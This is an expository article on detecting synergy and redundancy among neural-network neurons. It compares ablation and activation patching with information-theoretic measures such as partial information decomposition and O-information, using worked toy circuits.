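# Detecting Higher-Order Interactions Among Neurons with Measures of Synergy and Redundancy

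## What removing or crediting single neurons can miss

A higher-order interaction among the neurons of an artificial neural network is an effect, or a piece of information, that belongs to a group of neurons and cannot be found by studying each one separately. In *Higher-Order Interactions in Complex Systems*, Pérez-Reche (2026) defines such an interaction as a coupling among three or more elements that does not break down into a sum of pairwise contributions. He traces the idea, which is older than its use on artificial networks, through the physics of interacting spins, a debate that ecologists began in the late 1960s over whether a third species can change how two others affect each other, and studies of neural populations since the mid-2000s.

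Interpretability research tries to work out what the parts of a trained artificial network do, and many of its methods score parts one at a time. These scores may mislead if some information can be read only from several neurons together (synergy), or if several neurons carry the same information, so that any of them can replace the others (redundancy). Researchers use information theory, the mathematics of uncertainty, to compute measures of both from recordings of neuron activity. Whether these measures reveal anything new depends on what the ordinary methods already find and where they fail.

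### Neurons, ablation and patching

A neuron in such a network is little more than a weighted sum. It takes the numbers coming from the previous layer, multiplies each by a weight that training has fixed, adds a constant, and passes the total through a simple nonlinear function:

a = σ(b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …)

The x's are the incoming numbers, the w's are the weights, b is a constant, and σ is the nonlinear function, often ReLU, which turns negative totals into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. The result, a, is the neuron's activation, which changes from input to input. In *Understanding Individual Neuron Importance Using Information Theory*, Amjad, Liu and Geiger (2018) worked partly with networks that have two hidden layers of 100 neurons each and sort images of handwritten digits into ten classes. Language models contain far more neurons of a similar kind, together with attention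 heads, which carry information from one position in the text to another. "Component" here means any such unit.

The most direct way to learn what a component does is to remove it. In an ablation, the experimenter replaces the component's activation with a value that carries no information about the current input, and measures how much the output changes. Zero ablation uses zero, and mean ablation uses the component's average activation over a dataset. In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) consider mean ablation slightly more principled, because there is nothing special about an activation of zero.

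Activation patching, their main subject, replaces a component's activation with the one it had on a different input. In one of their examples, the experimenter runs the model on the prompt "The Louvre is in" and saves the activations, then runs it on "The Colosseum is in" with one saved activation pasted in, and checks whether the answer moves from Rome towards Paris. Since the two prompts share their language and grammar, the patch changes only what concerns the landmark. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) also prefers such swaps, and cites the argument that replacing activations with zeros or averages takes a network too far from activations that could really occur. A later survey, *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), treats patching as the main technique for this kind of causal analysis.

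The choice between removal and patching can change the result substantially. *Cross-Layer Interaction under Weight-Space Ablation* (2026) used both methods to score five circuits (sets of components that together perform a task) in a pretrained model with 1.5 billion parameters. The patching and zero-ablation scores differed on all five circuits, by 0.224 to 0.852.

Patching also runs in two directions. In noising, the experimenter pastes activations from a corrupted prompt into a run on the clean one to find components the behaviour needs. In denoising, the experimenter pastes clean activations into a corrupted run to find components that are enough to restore the behaviour. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that the two directions are not symmetric, and the toy circuits below support this.

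Each ablation requires another run of the network, so researchers often estimate its effect instead. Gradient attribution takes the slope of the output with respect to a neuron's activation (the rate at which the output changes for a very small change in activation) and multiplies it by the change in activation that an ablation or patch would cause. The product is the neuron's credit for the output, and a single backward pass gives the slopes for all neurons. The credit equals the true effect when the output changes linearly with the neuron's activation, but it can be badly wrong when the relationship is nonlinear.

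### What activations tell about a target

One can also leave the network alone, record its activations over many inputs, and measure how much they tell an observer about some target, such as the class of an image. The starting point is entropy, the average uncertainty about a variable. If the target Y takes the value y with probability p(y), its entropy in bits is

H(Y) = Σ p(y) log₂(1/p(y)).

A fair coin has 1 bit of entropy, ten equally frequent digit classes have about 3.3 bits, and a variable that never changes has none. The conditional entropy H(Y|X) is the uncertainty about Y that remains, on average, after one has seen X. Mutual information is the difference:

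I(X;Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|X).

The mutual information I(X;Y) is 0 when X and Y are independent and equals H(Y), the entropy of Y, when X determines Y. X can be the activation of a single neuron or a pair of activations. For a pair, I(X₁,X₂;Y) measures how much an observer learns about Y from seeing both.

Wibral, Lizier and Priesemann (2014), in *Bits from Biology for Computational Intelligence*, give an example with three visual neurons, A, B and C, which either fire or stay silent. A and B respond to the same patch of the screen and always agree. Each carries 1 bit about which of four stimuli is showing, and together they still carry only 1 bit, so the pair is purely redundant. C responds to a different patch. A downstream neuron fires when exactly one of A and C fires, which is the exclusive-or (XOR) rule. Knowing only A or only C leaves even odds that the downstream neuron fires, so each alone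 carries 0 bits about it. A and C together determine whether it fires, so as a pair they carry 1 bit about it, all of it synergistic.

Amjad and colleagues tested whether a single neuron's mutual information with the class predicts the damage from removing it. They reduced each activation to one bit, above or below a threshold, and then ablated neurons in order of their scores. Across the whole digit network, removing the least informative neurons first did more harm than removing neurons at random. Within a single layer of ReLU neurons, removing less informative neurons did less harm, as expected. They suggest that neurons in early layers individually carry little information about the class, and that the class information there is available only from many of them jointly. This interpretation has some support, because an early layer as a whole must hold at least as much information about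 the class as the layer it feeds. But single-neuron scores cannot distinguish a joint code from many small, separate contributions, since both would produce low scores.

### Two meanings of "pairwise"

The word "pairwise" is ambiguous here because it can describe two different comparisons. In one, the pair is a neuron and the target, and the researcher computes I(X₁;Y) or removes one neuron and observes the output. In the other, the pair is two neurons, which the researcher scores together against the target, as I(X₁,X₂;Y), or removes together. Only the second kind of comparison reveals the interaction in the XOR example.

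The lectures *From statistical mechanics to information theory* (2010) contain both usages of "pairwise". They describe three variables, one of which is the target, where the third is the XOR of the other two. Any two of them look independent because the combinations 00, 01, 10 and 11 occur equally often, and the lectures conclude that no pairwise measure can detect the dependence. A few lines later, they consider how much information two activation levels together give about a condition. A measure of that kind would detect the XOR dependence.

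Here, the order of an interaction is the smallest number of components, excluding the target, that one must consider together for it to appear. XOR therefore has order two, though Pérez-Reche also counts the affected element, which makes it order three. For two-neuron scores to miss an interaction as well, it must have at least order three, and the simplest example is three-neuron parity.

### Four toy circuits

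Four small circuits show the differences exactly. In the first three, each neuron is on (1) or off (0), and the table describes an input that turns on every neuron and the output. Removing a neuron sets it to 0. In the fourth, the parity circuit, three neurons independently take the values +1 and −1 with equal probability, and the target is their product. For this circuit, the table gives accuracy over many inputs. "Restoring one" starts from a network in which all the circuit's neurons are off. For the last column, each neuron in the first three circuits is on half the time, independently of the others.

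| Circuit | Removing one neuron | Removing two | Restoring one, the rest removed | Information in one neuron about the output or target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both needed (AND, two neurons) | Output lost | Output lost | Nothing returns | 0.31 bits |
| Either suffices (OR, two neurons) | No effect | Output lost | Output returns in full | 0.31 bits |
| Three-way backup (any one of three suffices) | No effect | No effect | Output returns in full | 0.14 bits |
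| Three-neuron parity | Accuracy falls from 100% to 50% | Accuracy 50% | Accuracy stays at 50% | 0 bits |

Heimersheim and Nanda analyzed the AND and OR circuits under both noising and denoising. Noising one neuron of an AND pair breaks the output, so a sweep over single neurons finds both members. Denoising one of them does nothing, because the other is still corrupted. For an OR pair, noising one neuron does nothing, while denoising one restores the output. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) generalizes this to circuits made of such gates. Removal recovers complete AND gates but not complete OR gates, and restoring does the reverse. The paper adds an "adder" gate, in which the contributions sum, and either method finds it.

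The three-way backup is harder to detect than OR. The output changes only when all three neurons are removed, so an experimenter who tested only single and double removals would conclude that none of them matters. Gradient attribution on the intact network also misses them. Suppose that the output is the sum of the three neurons, capped at 1. With all three on, the sum before capping is 3, so a small change to any neuron leaves the output at 1, and every gradient is zero. Chen and colleagues likewise report that gradient scores from the clean run find none of the edges (connections between two components) in OR gates. A greedy search, which removes edges one at a time and keeps those whose removal hurts performance, does find the last remaining edge of an OR gate, but which edge remains depends on the order of the search.

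Philosophers of causation call an effect overdetermined when it has several causes and each would have been enough to produce it. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, uses their standard example: Suzy and Billy each throw a rock at a bottle at the same moment, and either throw alone would have broken it. Removing one throw at a time would therefore identify neither as a cause. Mueller expected this problem to be common in neural networks, which have many similar neurons side by side, but he conceded that nobody had yet documented simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model. He wrote that causes there usually add up, in which case each has some measurable effect of its own.

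*Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) has since reported something close to the backup in the table. It took a group of six neurons, linked to the pattern "an" plus a vowel, and tested all 64 of its subsets on 100 prompts. It measured the effect with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 when the model's next-word probabilities are unchanged and grows as they drift from the original. Removing any one of the six neurons left the divergence between 0.06 and 0.07. Of the five pairs that included the neuron strongest on its own, four kept the divergence below 0.5 with the other four neurons removed. However, the test used a network already stripped of nearly all other neurons of that type in the six layers, on prompts where the group was known to work, and the six neurons contribute unequally, so the backup is less clear-cut than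 in the table. It is also not universal. In another group from the same paper, which copies text from earlier in the prompt, removing a single neuron raised the divergence from 0.05 to 7.37.

Attention heads can also back each other up. In the small language model GPT-2, *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) found that removing a set of main and backup heads together did almost twice as much damage as the sum of their separate effects. Backups in real models tend to compensate only partly, though. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a measurement in which the backup made up for about 70% of the loss, and the remaining 30% is usually large enough to detect by removing a single component.

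Chen and colleagues checked their gates in GPT-2 small, on sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the model should continue with "Mary". They first sorted edges into gates by comparing the edges found by removal with those found by restoring. Then they removed one or two edges into the same receiving component, 30 times for each receiver. Removing one edge had about as much effect as removing two for AND gates, little effect for OR gates, and clearly less effect than removing two for adders. The OR result is almost guaranteed, because an edge was classed as OR exactly when removal had missed it. The comparison of one removal with two is better evidence, but it can't reveal a three-way backup because the third edge is still in place.

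### Why parity is different

Removing any one of the three neurons correctly shows that the network needs it to compute parity. Setting a neuron to zero makes the product zero, so the network can only guess the sign and is right half the time. Mean ablation gives the same result because the average of +1 and −1 is also zero. Replacing the neuron's value with its value from a randomly chosen input also gives 50% accuracy, since the product stays correct in half the cases and changes sign in the other half.

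Removing neurons cannot show that they encode the target jointly. In a relay, one neuron computes the whole answer and passes it to a second, which passes it to a third. Removing any of them lowers accuracy from 100% to 50%, exactly as with parity, yet each relay neuron carries the full 1 bit about the target, while each neuron in the parity circuit carries none on its own. Removing two neurons at once does not distinguish the circuits either. The usual measure of interaction, which *Cross-Layer Interaction under Weight-Space Ablation* also uses, is the effect of removing two components together minus the sum of their separate effects. For two neurons in either circuit, this is 50 − (50 + 50) = −50 percentage points. The sorting rule of Chen and colleagues would misclassify parity as an AND gate, because removal finds every member of the circuit and restoring finds none.

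Gradient credit reveals no more than removing single neurons does. The derivative of the product s₁s₂s₃ with respect to s₁ is s₂s₃, and multiplying it by s₁ gives the whole output. The same holds for s₂ and s₃, so each neuron is credited with the whole output, and the three credits add up to three times the output.

Restoring a single neuron misses parity, and so does measuring the mutual information between one neuron and the target. If an observer knows that s₁ = +1, the target equals s₂s₃, which is equally likely to be +1 or −1, so the observer has learned nothing about it. If the observer also knows that s₂ = +1, the target equals s₃, which is still equally likely to be +1 or −1. Any one or two of the neurons therefore carry 0 bits about the target, while all three together carry 1 bit. The same pattern holds for larger sets. *Quantifying High-order Interdependencies via Multivariate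 Extensions of the Mutual Information* (2019) proves that when n variables are bound together by XOR, any n − 1 of them are jointly independent. A screen that ranked neurons by their individual information, or even pairs by their joint information, would discard all three parity neurons.

The zeros depend on the activations being independent. In general, mutual information reflects how neurons vary together as well as how the network uses them. If the three backup neurons were exact copies of a fair coin, each would carry 1 bit instead of 0.14. Two copies feeding an AND gate would also carry 1 bit each. They would be redundant for an observer, who could predict the output from either one, but the network would need both because removing either destroys the output.

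Interventions could in principle separate all these cases. An experimenter who set a group of neurons to every combination of their values would have the circuit's complete truth table. This would mean testing eight settings for the parity circuit and 64 subsets for the six neurons above. The difficulty is finding the group, because a hidden layer of 100 neurons contains 4,950 pairs, 161,700 triples, and about 10³⁰ subsets in all. Mueller concludes that some search over sets of components may be necessary, but that testing all of them is infeasible.

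Recorded activations may offer an alternative, since the same recording can be used to examine any group of neurons without running the network again. Clauw, Marinazzo and Stramaglia (2022), in *Higher-order mutual information reveals synergistic sub-networks for multi-neuron importance*, noted that earlier work had mainly attributed importance to individual neurons, and they scored groups from activations instead. Can such a measure identify a parity triple, and distinguish it from a set of backups, without testing every combination?

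## Measures of synergy and redundancy in a group

The simplest way to score a pair of neurons is to take the information they carry together and subtract what each carries alone:

I(X₁,X₂;Y) − I(X₁;Y) − I(X₂;Y).

For an XOR pair, this gives 1 − 0 − 0 = 1 bit. For two neurons that both copy the target, it gives 1 − 1 − 1 = −1 bit. Positive values indicate synergy and negative values indicate redundancy. Griffith (2014), in *Quantifying Synergistic Information*, calls this the whole-minus-sum score and points out its main fault, which is that it equals the synergy minus the redundancy, so a pair with equal amounts of both scores zero.

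A score of zero can conceal equal amounts of synergy and redundancy, as two small circuits show. In the separate-bits circuit, the two neurons are independent fair coins and the target is the pair of outcomes, so each neuron supplies half of the answer. In the mixed circuit, each neuron holds two bits. Both neurons share one bit, R, and their other bits, A and B, are independent. The target consists of R together with A XOR B. In both circuits, each neuron carries 1 bit about the target and the pair carries 2 bits, so the score is 2 − 1 − 1 = 0. But the mixed circuit contains 1 bit of redundancy (R) and 1 bit of synergy (A XOR B), while the separate-bits circuit seems to contain neither. No formula that uses only these three mutual informations could distinguish the circuits.

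### Four parts and three equations

The partial information decomposition (PID), which Williams and Beer introduced in *Nonnegative Decomposition of Multivariate Information* (2010), is an attempt to measure synergy and redundancy separately. It divides the information that two neurons, or "sources", carry about a target into four parts:

- redundancy (Red), which either neuron provides;
- the unique information of each neuron (Unq₁ and Unq₂), which that neuron provides and the other does not;
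- synergy (Syn), which only the two together provide.

Three equations link these parts to mutual information:

I(X₁;Y) = Red + Unq₁

I(X₂;Y) = Red + Unq₂

I(X₁,X₂;Y) = Red + Unq₁ + Unq₂ + Syn

The joint distribution of the activations and the target determines the left side of each equation, which leaves three equations for four unknowns. Fixing one part determines the others by subtraction. For both circuits above, the equations hold for any redundancy r between 0 and 1 bit, with 1 − r bits unique to each neuron and r bits of synergy.

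Williams and Beer therefore set out conditions that redundancy should meet. The order of the neurons should not matter, the redundancy of a single neuron should equal its mutual information with the target, and adding a neuron should never increase redundancy. *On extractable shared information* (2017) observes that these conditions put only crude bounds on the parts. In the AND pair from the toy circuits, each neuron carries 0.31 bits about the output, and the two together carry 0.81 bits. If no part may be negative, any redundancy from 0 to 0.31 bits satisfies the conditions, so the synergy can be anywhere from 0.19 to 0.50 bits.

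The gap between synergy and redundancy needs no further definition. Subtracting the first two equations from the third gives

Syn − Red = I(X₁,X₂;Y) − I(X₁;Y) − I(X₂;Y),

which is the whole-minus-sum score again. *Redundancy and synergy in dual decompositions of mutual information gain* (2016) credits Williams and Beer with this result, in the form of Red − Syn, which has the older name co-information. It follows that a definition that assigns more redundancy to a pair must also assign it exactly as much more synergy.

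### Three definitions of redundancy

Williams and Beer's own measure, I_min, compares the neurons on one target value at a time. The information that a neuron X gives about a particular value y is

I(X;Y=y) = Σ p(x|y) log₂ [p(y|x)/p(y)],

where the sum runs over the neuron's possible activations x. I_min takes the smaller of the two neurons' results for each y and averages these minima over the target's distribution.

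Minimum mutual information takes the averages first and the minimum afterwards:

Red = min{I(X₁;Y), I(X₂;Y)}.

Liardi, Down and colleagues (2026), in *The mathematical landscape of partial information decomposition*, trace this definition to Barrett, who designed it for Gaussian (normally distributed) variables. Riedl and Rosas (2026), in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, call it canonical for that case but warn that it may be inappropriate elsewhere, except as an upper bound on redundancy. The difference between synergy and redundancy is the same under any definition of redundancy, so the formula also gives an upper bound on synergy. Under this formula, the less informative neuron never has unique information, and any information it adds to that of the more informative neuron counts as synergy.

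Bertschinger and colleagues start from unique information instead:

Unq₁ = min over Q of I_Q(X₁;Y|X₂).

The conditional mutual information I(X₁;Y|X₂) is the information X₁ adds about the target Y when X₂ is already known. Q is any joint distribution that keeps the true relations between X₁ and Y and between X₂ and Y, but may change how X₁ and X₂ vary together. The motivation comes from decision theory. Suppose someone must choose an action whose payoff depends on Y. If seeing X₂ would serve them at least as well as seeing X₁, whatever the payoffs, then X₁ has no unique information about Y.

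The table compares the definitions on five pairs, including a new pair of class detectors. For this pair, inputs fall equally often into three classes. One neuron fires only for the first class, and the other only for the third. Each entry gives redundancy and then synergy, in bits.

| Pair of neurons | I_min | Minimum mutual information | Bertschinger's definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| XOR | 0 and 1 | 0 and 1 | 0 and 1 |
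| AND | 0.31 and 0.50 | 0.31 and 0.50 | 0.31 and 0.50 |
| Mixed circuit | 1 and 1 | 1 and 1 | 1 and 1 |
| Separate bits | 1 and 1 | 1 and 1 | 0 and 0 |
| Class detectors | 0.58 and 0.33 | 0.92 and 0.67 | 0.25 and 0 |

On the separate-bits circuit, I_min and minimum mutual information assign 1 bit of redundancy to two independent coins. They must then assign 1 bit of synergy as well, even though the target can be read off one coin at a time. Harder and colleagues objected to this behaviour of I_min in *A Bivariate Measure of Redundant Information* (2012). As Liardi and colleagues summarize the objection, I_min compares amounts of information without checking that the information is the same.

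Each of the two class detectors carries 0.92 bits about the class. Minimum mutual information treats these as the same 0.92 bits, so the 0.67 bits that the other detector adds count as synergy. Bertschinger's definition finds no synergy, which seems more sensible for two neurons that each recognize a different class. According to Liardi and colleagues, critics argue that this definition exaggerates redundancy by introducing correlations between the sources that are not in the data.

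For two Gaussian sources and a single Gaussian target, the three definitions always give the same values. If a researcher models activations as Gaussian, the definitions will therefore agree on the synergy whether or not they would agree for the real activations.

### Conditions that cannot all hold

As a remedy, Harder and colleagues proposed the identity property, which says that when the target is the pair (X₁,X₂), redundancy should equal the mutual information between the two neurons. Two independent coins then have no redundancy. Bertschinger's definition has this property, but not everyone accepts the property. Renaming the four outcomes of the two coins 1, 2, 3 and 4 removes any sign that the target consists of two coins. If both coins land on 0, each rules out the outcome in which both land on 1, and some researchers count this shared exclusion as redundancy.

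The identity property also conflicts with another reasonable condition, that making the target more detailed should never lower the redundancy. In the AND pair, the output is a function of the two activations, so the pair of activations is a more detailed target than the output. The neurons are independent, so by the identity property they have no redundancy about the pair of activations. If the second condition also held, they would have no redundancy about the output either, but every definition in the table gives 0.31 bits. Bertschinger's definition keeps the identity property, and Rauh, Bertschinger and colleagues (2014) confirm in *Reconsidering unique information* that it violates the second condition.

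They also proved that no decomposition for larger groups can extend Bertschinger's measures and keep every part nonnegative. The usual counterexample has two neurons, X₁ and X₂, that behave like independent fair coins, a third neuron, X₃ = X₁ XOR X₂, and a target that copies all three. Any two neurons are independent and together determine the target, so the identity property rules out redundancy between them. But X₂ and X₃ together determine X₁, so the 1 bit that X₁ carries belongs to the part "available from X₁, or from X₂ and X₃ together". The same argument applies to X₂ and to X₃, so three different parts contain 1 bit each. The target has only 2 bits of entropy, so some other part must be negative.

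Liardi and colleagues count at least 19 proposed definitions of redundancy and find no consensus. Bertschinger's meets 16 of the properties they checked, more than any other, but it gives a full decomposition only for two sources. Liardi and colleagues also prove that no definition satisfying Williams and Beer's conditions can obey a chain rule for the target. Mutual information does obey one, so the information about two target variables equals the information about the first plus the information about the second given the first.

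Some researchers accept negative parts and interpret them as misinformation about the target. Others question how synergy is calculated. In *A novel approach to multivariate redundancy and synergy*, Kolchinsky (2019) argues that synergy need not follow from redundancy by the counting rule for overlapping sets. He defines the information that at least one source provides on its own, and defines synergy as any further information the group carries.

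Gottwald and Braun (2024), in *On the Structure of Information*, deny that amounts of information add up like parts of a whole. In their account, an observer draws a conclusion about the target from each neuron separately and then combines the conclusions. Synergy is what the observer would gain by seeing both activations together. For XOR, each separate conclusion is that the output is equally likely to be on or off, so the whole bit is synergy. An AND pair has no synergy by this definition, because each neuron leads to a different conclusion about the output when it is on than when it is off. An observer with both conclusions can therefore work out both activations.

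The same AND pair can therefore have 0.50 bits of synergy or none, depending on the definition. A synergy value from PID means little unless the researcher states the definition used.

### Groups of three or more neurons

With more neurons, PID needs more parts. Each part corresponds to a list of groups of neurons, any of which can provide the same information. For example, {1}{23} is the information available both from neuron 1 alone and from neurons 2 and 3 together. No group on a list may contain another, since any group that includes neuron 1 can provide whatever neuron 1 provides.

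| Sources | Parts |
|---|---|
| 2 | 4 |
| 3 | 18 |
| 4 | 166 |
| 5 | 7,579 |
| 6 | 7,828,352 |

Griffith sorts the 18 parts for three neurons into 3 unique parts, 7 redundant parts and 8 synergistic parts, which no single neuron provides. The number of parts grows with the Dedekind numbers, a sequence from combinatorics. Riedl and Rosas consider the full decomposition intractable for six or more variables.

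For small groups, PID's extra detail can be useful. Given the true distribution, PID can distinguish three neurons that encode a one-bit target by parity from three that each copy it exactly. It assigns the whole bit to {123}, the information that requires all three neurons, in the parity case, and to {1}{2}{3}, the information that any one of them provides, in the case of copies.

### One number for the whole group

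O-information gives up the separate parts in exchange for a single number that is easier to compute. It has no designated target, so a researcher who wants to study neurons and a target together includes the target as one more variable. It combines two extensions of mutual information, which *Hyperharmonic analysis for the study of high-order information-theoretic signals* (2020) credits to Watanabe in 1960 and Han in 1978. Watanabe's total correlation is

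TC = Σ H(Xᵢ) − H(X₁,…,Xₙ).

It is the sum of the variables' separate uncertainties minus their joint uncertainty, and it is zero when they are independent. Han's dual total correlation is

DTC = H(X₁,…,Xₙ) − Σ H(Xᵢ | all the others).

Each term in this sum is the uncertainty about one variable that remains after one has seen all the others. DTC is the joint uncertainty minus these private remainders. *THOI* (2025), which presents a software library for such measures, relates TC to collective constraints on the variables and DTC to randomness that they share. O-information is the difference:

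Ω = TC − DTC.

Positive values mean that redundancy dominates, and negative values mean that synergy does.

Two parity neurons and their target, the XOR of the two, each have 1 bit of entropy. Any two of these variables determine the third, so their joint entropy is 2 bits, and each variable has no entropy left given the other two. TC is therefore 3 − 2 = 1 bit, DTC is 2 − 0 = 2 bits, and Ω is 1 − 2 = −1 bit. For three identical fair bits, the joint entropy is 1 bit, so TC is 3 − 1 = 2 bits, DTC is 1 − 0 = 1 bit, and Ω is 2 − 1 = +1 bit.

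With two neurons and a target, Ω equals Red − Syn under any definition of redundancy, so disputes over the definition do not affect it. But its size depends on the number of variables, so raw scores from groups of different sizes are not directly comparable. For example, Ω is n − 2 for n identical bits and −(n − 2) for n bits linked by parity.

The score can also be misleading because it has no target. Three neurons that copy one another score +1 even if they carry no information about the class of the input. Adding the class as a fourth variable leaves the score at +1, because an unrelated variable adds nothing to TC or DTC. A positive score for a group that includes the target is therefore not evidence that the neurons share information about it.

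### Synergy and redundancy that cancel

Suppose a group of six variables consists of the parity trio and the three identical bits, and the two trios are independent of each other. Entropies of independent sets add, so TC and DTC add too. The group therefore has Ω = −1 + 1 = 0, the same score as six unrelated bits.

S-information, the sum TC + DTC, is a partial remedy. It also equals the sum of the mutual information between each variable and all the rest. *Hyperharmonic analysis for the study of high-order information-theoretic signals* describes it as covering dependence of every order.

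| Group | TC | DTC | O-information | S-information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two parity neurons and their target | 1 | 2 | −1 | 3 |
| Three identical bits | 2 | 1 | +1 | 3 |
| Both trios together | 3 | 3 | 0 | 6 |
| Six independent bits | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Three separate pairs of identical bits | 3 | 3 | 0 | 6 |

If the O-information is zero and the S-information is large, the six bits can't all be unrelated. But three pairs of identical bits have the same two scores as the two trios together, even though the pairs contain no interaction among more than two variables.

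S-information is more useful for interpreting a change in O-information. In *Statistical Dark Matter*, Liardi, Rosas and colleagues (2026) fitted models with only pairwise interactions to simulated distributions with higher-order interactions. O-information was higher in the fitted models than in the original distributions, which could have meant more redundancy or less synergy. S-information was lower, so they inferred that the models had lost synergy.

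The gradients of O-information are another partial remedy. Pérez-Reche describes them as the change in Ω when one variable is removed from the group, which shows whether that variable contributes redundancy or synergy. Removing one member of the parity trio from the six variables above makes the other two unrelated, and the score of the rest is +1. The gradient for that variable is 0 − 1 = −1. Removing one of the identical bits instead gives a score of −1 for the rest, because the remaining pair contributes nothing, so the gradient is +1. The gradients therefore label all six variables correctly. In the three separate pairs, every gradient is zero.

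Gradients can miss redundancy and synergy when the same neuron takes part in both. In the mixed circuit, each neuron holds a shared bit and a parity bit. Ω for the two neurons and the target is 0, and it stays at 0 when any one variable is removed, because O-information is zero for any two variables. Every gradient is therefore 0, although the circuit contains 1 bit of redundancy and 1 bit of synergy.

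### Synergy from a plain sum

XOR is an unusual operation, but synergy does not depend on anything like it. Let a readout Y add the activations of two neurons and some noise:

Y = X₁ + X₂ + N,

where X₁, X₂ and N are independent Gaussian variables, each with variance 1. For Gaussian variables, the information gained about Y is ½ log₂ of the ratio between its variance before and after the observation. The variance of Y is 3. Knowing X₁ reduces it to 2, so each neuron carries ½ log₂(3/2) = 0.29 bits. Knowing both neurons reduces it to 1, so together they carry ½ log₂ 3 = 0.79 bits.

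Minimum mutual information gives 0.29 bits of redundancy, no unique information, and 0.79 − 0.29 = 0.50 bits of synergy. O-information is 0.29 + 0.29 − 0.79 = −0.21 bits. The pair counts as mainly synergistic on both measures, although the readout only adds its inputs.

Another definition of redundancy would not remove the problem. I_min and Bertschinger's definition give the same values here because the variables are Gaussian. Kolchinsky distinguishes between redundancy due to correlated sources and "mechanistic" redundancy, which independent neurons can have if they relate to the target in similar ways. Even if one rejected the mechanistic kind and set redundancy to zero, the three equations would still give 0.21 bits of synergy.

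An ablation shows no interaction in this circuit. On every input, removing X₁ changes Y by −X₁, removing X₂ changes it by −X₂, and removing both changes it by −(X₁ + X₂), the sum of the separate effects.

The surplus of 0.21 bits comes from the logarithm. Each neuron accounts for one third of the variance of Y, and these contributions add exactly to two thirds. But reducing the variance from 3 to 2 provides fewer bits than reducing it from 2 to 1. The neuron observed second provides 0.50 bits, because the first no longer acts as noise. Gottwald and Braun's definition, however, gives zero synergy for the sum, for the same reason as for AND. Each activation leads to a different conclusion about Y, so the combined conclusions already identify both activations.

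The size and sign of O-information also depend on the noise variance and the correlation between the neurons, although the readout always adds the same two activations. If the noise has a variance of 0.01 instead of 1, O-information drops to −2.83 bits. If the variance stays at 1 and the neurons become positively correlated, O-information rises, crosses zero at a correlation of about 0.31, and reaches +0.19 bits at 0.5.

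### Why independent neurons always score zero or less

The additive readout is an instance of a general result. Liardi and colleagues prove in *Statistical Dark Matter* that when independent sources feed a single target, the O-information of the sources and the target is never positive. This holds for any function, with or without noise. Their proof first rewrites O-information, for any group of neurons and a target Y, as

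Ω = TC(neurons) − DTC(neurons | Y),

where the last term is the dual total correlation of the neurons for an observer who knows Y. Independent neurons have a total correlation of zero, and a dual total correlation cannot be negative, so Ω is zero or less.

This effect is called "explaining away". If the sum Y is high and X₁ is low, X₂ was probably high. The two neurons are unrelated in general, but among inputs with the same Y they have a correlation of −0.5, which corresponds to 0.21 bits of mutual information. This accounts for the entire synergy surplus. In the separate-bits circuit, knowing the target creates no such dependence, so the score is zero.

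The toy circuits show that we can conclude little from a negative O-information. The values below are for the neurons and the output together, when the neurons are independent and each is on half the time.

| Circuit | O-information (bits) |
|---|---|
| Both needed (AND, two neurons) | −0.19 |
| Either suffices (OR, two neurons) | −0.19 |
| Three-way backup | −0.21 |
| Three-neuron parity | −2 |

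The three-way backup has negative O-information even though any of its neurons can replace the others. An observer who sees one neuron on knows that the output is on, but must check all three to be sure that it is off. The sign of O-information therefore distinguishes a parity triple from backups that copy one another, but not from backups that activate independently. Parity and the independent backup have scores of different sizes here, but noise in a parity circuit would bring its score closer to zero.

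AND and OR have identical scores because swapping the labels 0 and 1 on the neurons and the output turns one into the other. Swapping labels does not change entropies or the values of any of the 19 definitions in the PID review by Liardi and colleagues, so none of these measures can distinguish an AND pair from an OR pair when each neuron is on half the time. Ablation can distinguish them because setting a neuron to zero treats "on" and "off" differently.

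Suppose instead that each neuron responds to the same feature of the input with its own independent noise, so that the neurons are independent given the feature. *Statistical Dark Matter* shows that O-information for the neurons and the feature then equals the total correlation among the neurons, which is never negative. The choice of target can therefore decide the sign of O-information. For example, when two Gaussian neurons of variance 1 have a correlation of 0.2 that comes entirely from a shared Gaussian feature, O-information is +0.03 bits with the feature as the target and −0.09 bits with the neurons' sum plus noise of variance 1 as the target.

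O-information can be negative even when variables affect one another only in pairs. Pérez-Reche gives the example of three magnetic spins, each of which can point up or down. Forces act only between pairs of spins, and the two spins in each pair tend to point in opposite directions. This cannot happen in all three pairs at once. If the six arrangements in which one spin points opposite to the other two are equally likely, O-information is −0.17 bits.

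### What an observer can learn

These examples show that statistical synergy does not require a nonlinear or non-additive operation, so finding it in a group of neurons does not prove that the network combines them through such an operation.

Defenders of the measures can reply that synergy is meant to describe what an observer can learn, not the mechanism. Someone who sees both neurons in the additive circuit learns 0.21 bits more than the sum of what each neuron provides separately. Riedl and Rosas accept this consequence in research on people who answer questions with the help of an AI system. The process behind the joint performance appeared to be additive in the underlying abilities and difficulties, yet they still regard the resulting information as genuinely synergistic.

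The defence is sound, but it leaves open how hard the information is to extract. Researchers often extract it with probes, simple models trained to predict a target from activations. In the additive circuit, the best prediction of Y is X₁ + X₂. A linear probe that reads both neurons would find this, so it would miss none of the 0.50 bits of synergy. For XOR, a linear or logistic regression would give both neurons a weight of zero and learn nothing. O-information is negative in both cases, so its sign doesn't distinguish them.

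## Estimating these measures from continuous activations

The toy circuits came with exact probabilities. For a trained network, a researcher must estimate every entropy from a table of activations, with a row for each input and a column for each neuron. The activations are usually continuous and the network adds no randomness of its own, so the measure being estimated may itself be infinite.

### Infinite information in a network without noise

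Researchers first met the problem in studies of the information plane, which plots the information a layer carries about the input against the information it carries about the class during training. The studies disagreed, and Geiger (2020), in *On Information Plane Analyses of Neural Network Classifiers*, argued that results from different estimators are not directly comparable. A network without noise always produces the same activations L from the same input X, so I(X;L) is the entropy of L. If the inputs vary continuously and the neurons use a common activation function such as tanh or the sigmoid, this entropy is infinite, because a real number can hold unlimited detail. *How Does Information Bottleneck Help Deep Learning?* (2023) shows that the information can be finite in ReLU networks, because a ReLU neuron maps a whole range of inputs to zero. It is still infinite if any continuous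 variation remains in the activations.

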